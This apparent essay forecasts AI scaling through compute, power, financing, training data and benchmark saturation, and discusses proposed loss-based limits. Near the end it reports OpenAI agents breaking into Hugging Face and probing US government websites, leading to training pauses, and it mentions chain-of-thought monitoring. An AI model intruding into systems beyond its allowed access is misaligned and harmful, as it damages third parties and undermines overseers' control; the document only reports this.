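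The supply figure for all chips comes from an Epoch AI estimate that a Russian technology site reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 4.6-fold rise in the headline is in capacity for serving AI agents, which depends heavily on memory. Raw arithmetic capacity, which is closer to what pretraining needs, rose 2.6-fold. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues give a similar rate in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, citing Epoch AI's expectation that the number of AI chips worldwide will double about every nine months, from 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

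Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If Hyperion then opens on schedule, the size of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year since July 2026, which corresponds to a gain of around four points a year on GPQA Diamond.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centers has grown more slowly than their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the record for power has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which implies that computation per watt at the leading sites rises about 1.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin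 should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and plans to have 30 by 2030, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. If computing per watt improves at the same rate, OpenAI's computing capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Even that may be optimistic, since Tangermann cites reports that about half the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation, partly because electrical components are scarce.

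Epoch AI's estimate for a US national project gives a rough upper limit on how far compute could be concentrated. Devoting 27 million H100 equivalents, most of the country's AI chips, to the project for 100 days would yield around 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. That is 600 times Grok 4's compute, which implies a gain of 33 points at a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase.

### Money

AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, its researchers expected the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the companies' operating cash flow within months. After that, the companies would have to fund further growth in investment from reserves, new shares or debt.

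Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gives similar support to the data centres.

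Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest supported portion of the chip loan and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without support, which was riskier partly because they would recover it last. Some investors were still willing to lend that money, relying on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on scaling, which seems right for the next year or two. But most of the lenders in this case relied on Broadcom or Google, which have an interest in selling more equipment. If AI revenue disappointed, the borrowers and their guarantors would suffer together. Satariano and colleagues point to railways and the dot-com bubble, where investors overbuilt technologies that eventually proved useful.

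### Training text

Compute is useful for pretraining only if there is something to train on. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best number of tokens is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

For 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, that means 58 trillion tokens and a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters, and for 10<sup>28</sup> it means 183 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute needs about three times as much text, and the supply of good human writing doesn't triple every year or two.

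Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts current frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest of them may already use as much as a 10<sup>28</sup> run would call for. Larger models could get more from the same text, but only up to a point. If a model starts from the best split of compute and its size then grows without limit, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula lets it reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

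$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Developers can also use compute to make training data. They can generate new text with existing models, and reinforcement learning produces its own training material when a program can check the answers. This eases the limit on data most in mathematics and programming, and less in subjects where checking an answer requires an experiment.

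### Tests with room left

GPQA Diamond can't measure what these runs achieve. Extrapolating in a straight line would put a model with ten times GPT-6 Astra's compute at 108%. If the ceiling is 98.2%, the higher of the two estimates from the audit of faulty questions, GPT-6 Astra is fewer than four questions below that ceiling. Even a successor that reached it would score only slightly higher, and the difference could be luck.

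FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had far more room for improvement at the end of 2025. The record on Tier 4, its hardest section, was 19%, which Gemini 3 Pro set that November (Epoch AI, 2025). By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected the problems between the two results, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections don't explain a difference that large.

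Training compute doesn't explain the rise from 19% to 97.6% on Tier 4 either. That rise is 5.2 units of log-odds. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, it would take six and a half tenfold increases. Fivefold yearly growth gives only about 0.6 of a tenfold increase in ten months. For compute to account for the whole gain, the slope on Tier 4 would have to be eleven times as steep as on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning training, longer answers and better methods must account for much of the gain, and perhaps the problems were also closer in difficulty than they looked.

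The Epoch Capabilities Index rose less sharply. The best score went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured since September 2024. Exponential growth in compute would produce a steady rise like this, but so would steady improvement in methods.

Some newer tests try to avoid a ceiling by using larger tasks. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. The programs can range from ten lines of code to millions. At the time of an Epoch AI interview, the best models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines but had not finished any of the hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, who works on the benchmark, guessed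 that they might do so with more tokens. He had meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models had already mastered many of its early tasks.

Such tests make the effect of training compute harder to measure. A single attempt can use a billion tokens, so the result depends heavily on how much inference compute the tester allows. The tests are also expensive to make. Greg Burnham suggests viewing the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, which makes millions of dollars seem less alarming.

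### Why forecasters disagree

Pachocki expects scaling to keep yielding benefits because lower pretraining loss has repeatedly produced abilities that nobody designed. He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining itself. In his post for OpenAI, he recalls that its models suddenly began solving open mathematics problems, and he thinks a similarly sudden burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

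A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, but a new training method has to work in experiments, and one that looks good in small runs may fail in large ones. This difference, which Pachocki partly grants, weakens the comparison with mathematics. AI systems that produced a thousand promising ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Pachocki's answer is that researchers have missed simple insights for years, so some large gains may need little more than the idea.

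Epoch AI's researchers make a less ambitious case, that larger pretraining runs paused because chips were scarce and reasoning training was cheaper. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made a similar point in a social media post quoted by Transformer, saying pretraining was on hold until reasoning caught up to "log-linear returns". The best evidence for their view is that both conditions have changed, since large sites have opened and reasoning training has become expensive. But this only explains why developers would try larger runs again. Any estimate of what a run of 10<sup>27</sup> or 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would add is still an extrapolation.

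Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main reason, drawn from OpenAI's charts, is that reinforcement learning gave large gains while it was a tiny part of training, but another tenfold increase now means a much larger total. The pause in record-breaking data centres until late 2027 gives his date some independent support. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026 after barely moving for years, so pretraining evidently was not exhausted as a source of gains, as it had seemed to be. Ord doubts the shape of that curve, but this evidence counts against his forecast unless the whole fall is an artefact.

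Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what children and animals learn by observing the physical world. One reply, from Patel, is that people born blind or deaf miss a huge amount of sensory information and are no less intelligent. LeCun could answer that touch and movement are enough. His view is compatible with every score in the previous tables, because a system can answer graduate science questions, and even prove theorems, without being able to learn to drive in 20 hours.

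Patel is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks AI has improved mainly because developers added more and better data, much of it written by paid experts for one narrow task after another. By adulthood, a person has met perhaps 200 million words, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the factor of 8.5 above is far too small to close that gap. If he is right, buying chips without buying data will improve models less than hoped.

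I don't think this is an argument against compute. More training text means more training compute by the formula $6ND$, and Patel counts the computation spent on generating good examples as part of the data. He also concedes that inefficient learning may not matter commercially, since a developer trains a model once and can use it in billions of sessions. His argument bears more on what a forecast can cover, because it suggests rapid gains where developers can collect or generate examples and much slower gains on tasks that nobody has prepared a model for.

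### How earlier forecasts did

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which the best new models were mid-sized. Anthropic had removed its promise of Claude 3.5 Opus from its website. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. The article also gave a different explanation for the missing Opus from the research company SemiAnalysis, which said that the model had turned out well and that Anthropic used it to write training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it.

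The observation was accurate, and smaller models with better training dominated 2025. The evidence weighs against the stronger conclusion many people drew, that pretraining had stopped producing gains. GPT-4.5 was consistent with the 12-point line, and pretraining produced further gains in 2026, though not necessarily because of larger runs.

Forecasts about hardware have mostly been more accurate than forecasts about ability, probably because a data centre takes a year or two to build and is visible from a satellite. Colossus 2 became the largest site by computing capacity, as Lee expected. No disclosed run has contradicted You's forecast about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Lee also expected that Fairwater Wisconsin could do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. That date looks too early, because Epoch AI now expects Microsoft to finish the site in the second quarter of 2028.

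Benchmarks have usually saturated sooner than people expected, but GPQA Diamond was an exception. Burnham dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and its makers had not even known that reasoning models were coming.

### Limits by choice

Developers could also choose to slow scaling. Pachocki proposes that they agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

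A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it would also count improvements in methods. But reasoning training and longer answers raise ability without lowering the loss, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that a limit on loss therefore misses at least half of what matters.

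It is also hard to know how near such a limit would be. With the same exponent as before, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 1.7 times as much effective compute if the loss floor is zero, and 21 times as much if the floor is 0.6. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold a year, the reduction would take about two months in the first case and fourteen in the second.

So far this is one company's proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to it, and PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft has supported publishing the losses, which is a much smaller commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing frontier AI development, but according to thezvi the company told prospective shareholders that this "does not describe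 our own model development or release timelines".

OpenAI has already paused some training voluntarily. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, Axios reported, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

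Pauses of this length hardly affect a trend in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and accuracy rises 12 points with each tenfold increase, a two-week pause delays a gain of a third of a point, and a six-month pause delays about four points. Developers may even recover those four points after the pause, because construction continues in the meantime and the next run can start on more chips. An agreed limit on loss, by contrast, would still constrain a developer that had more chips.
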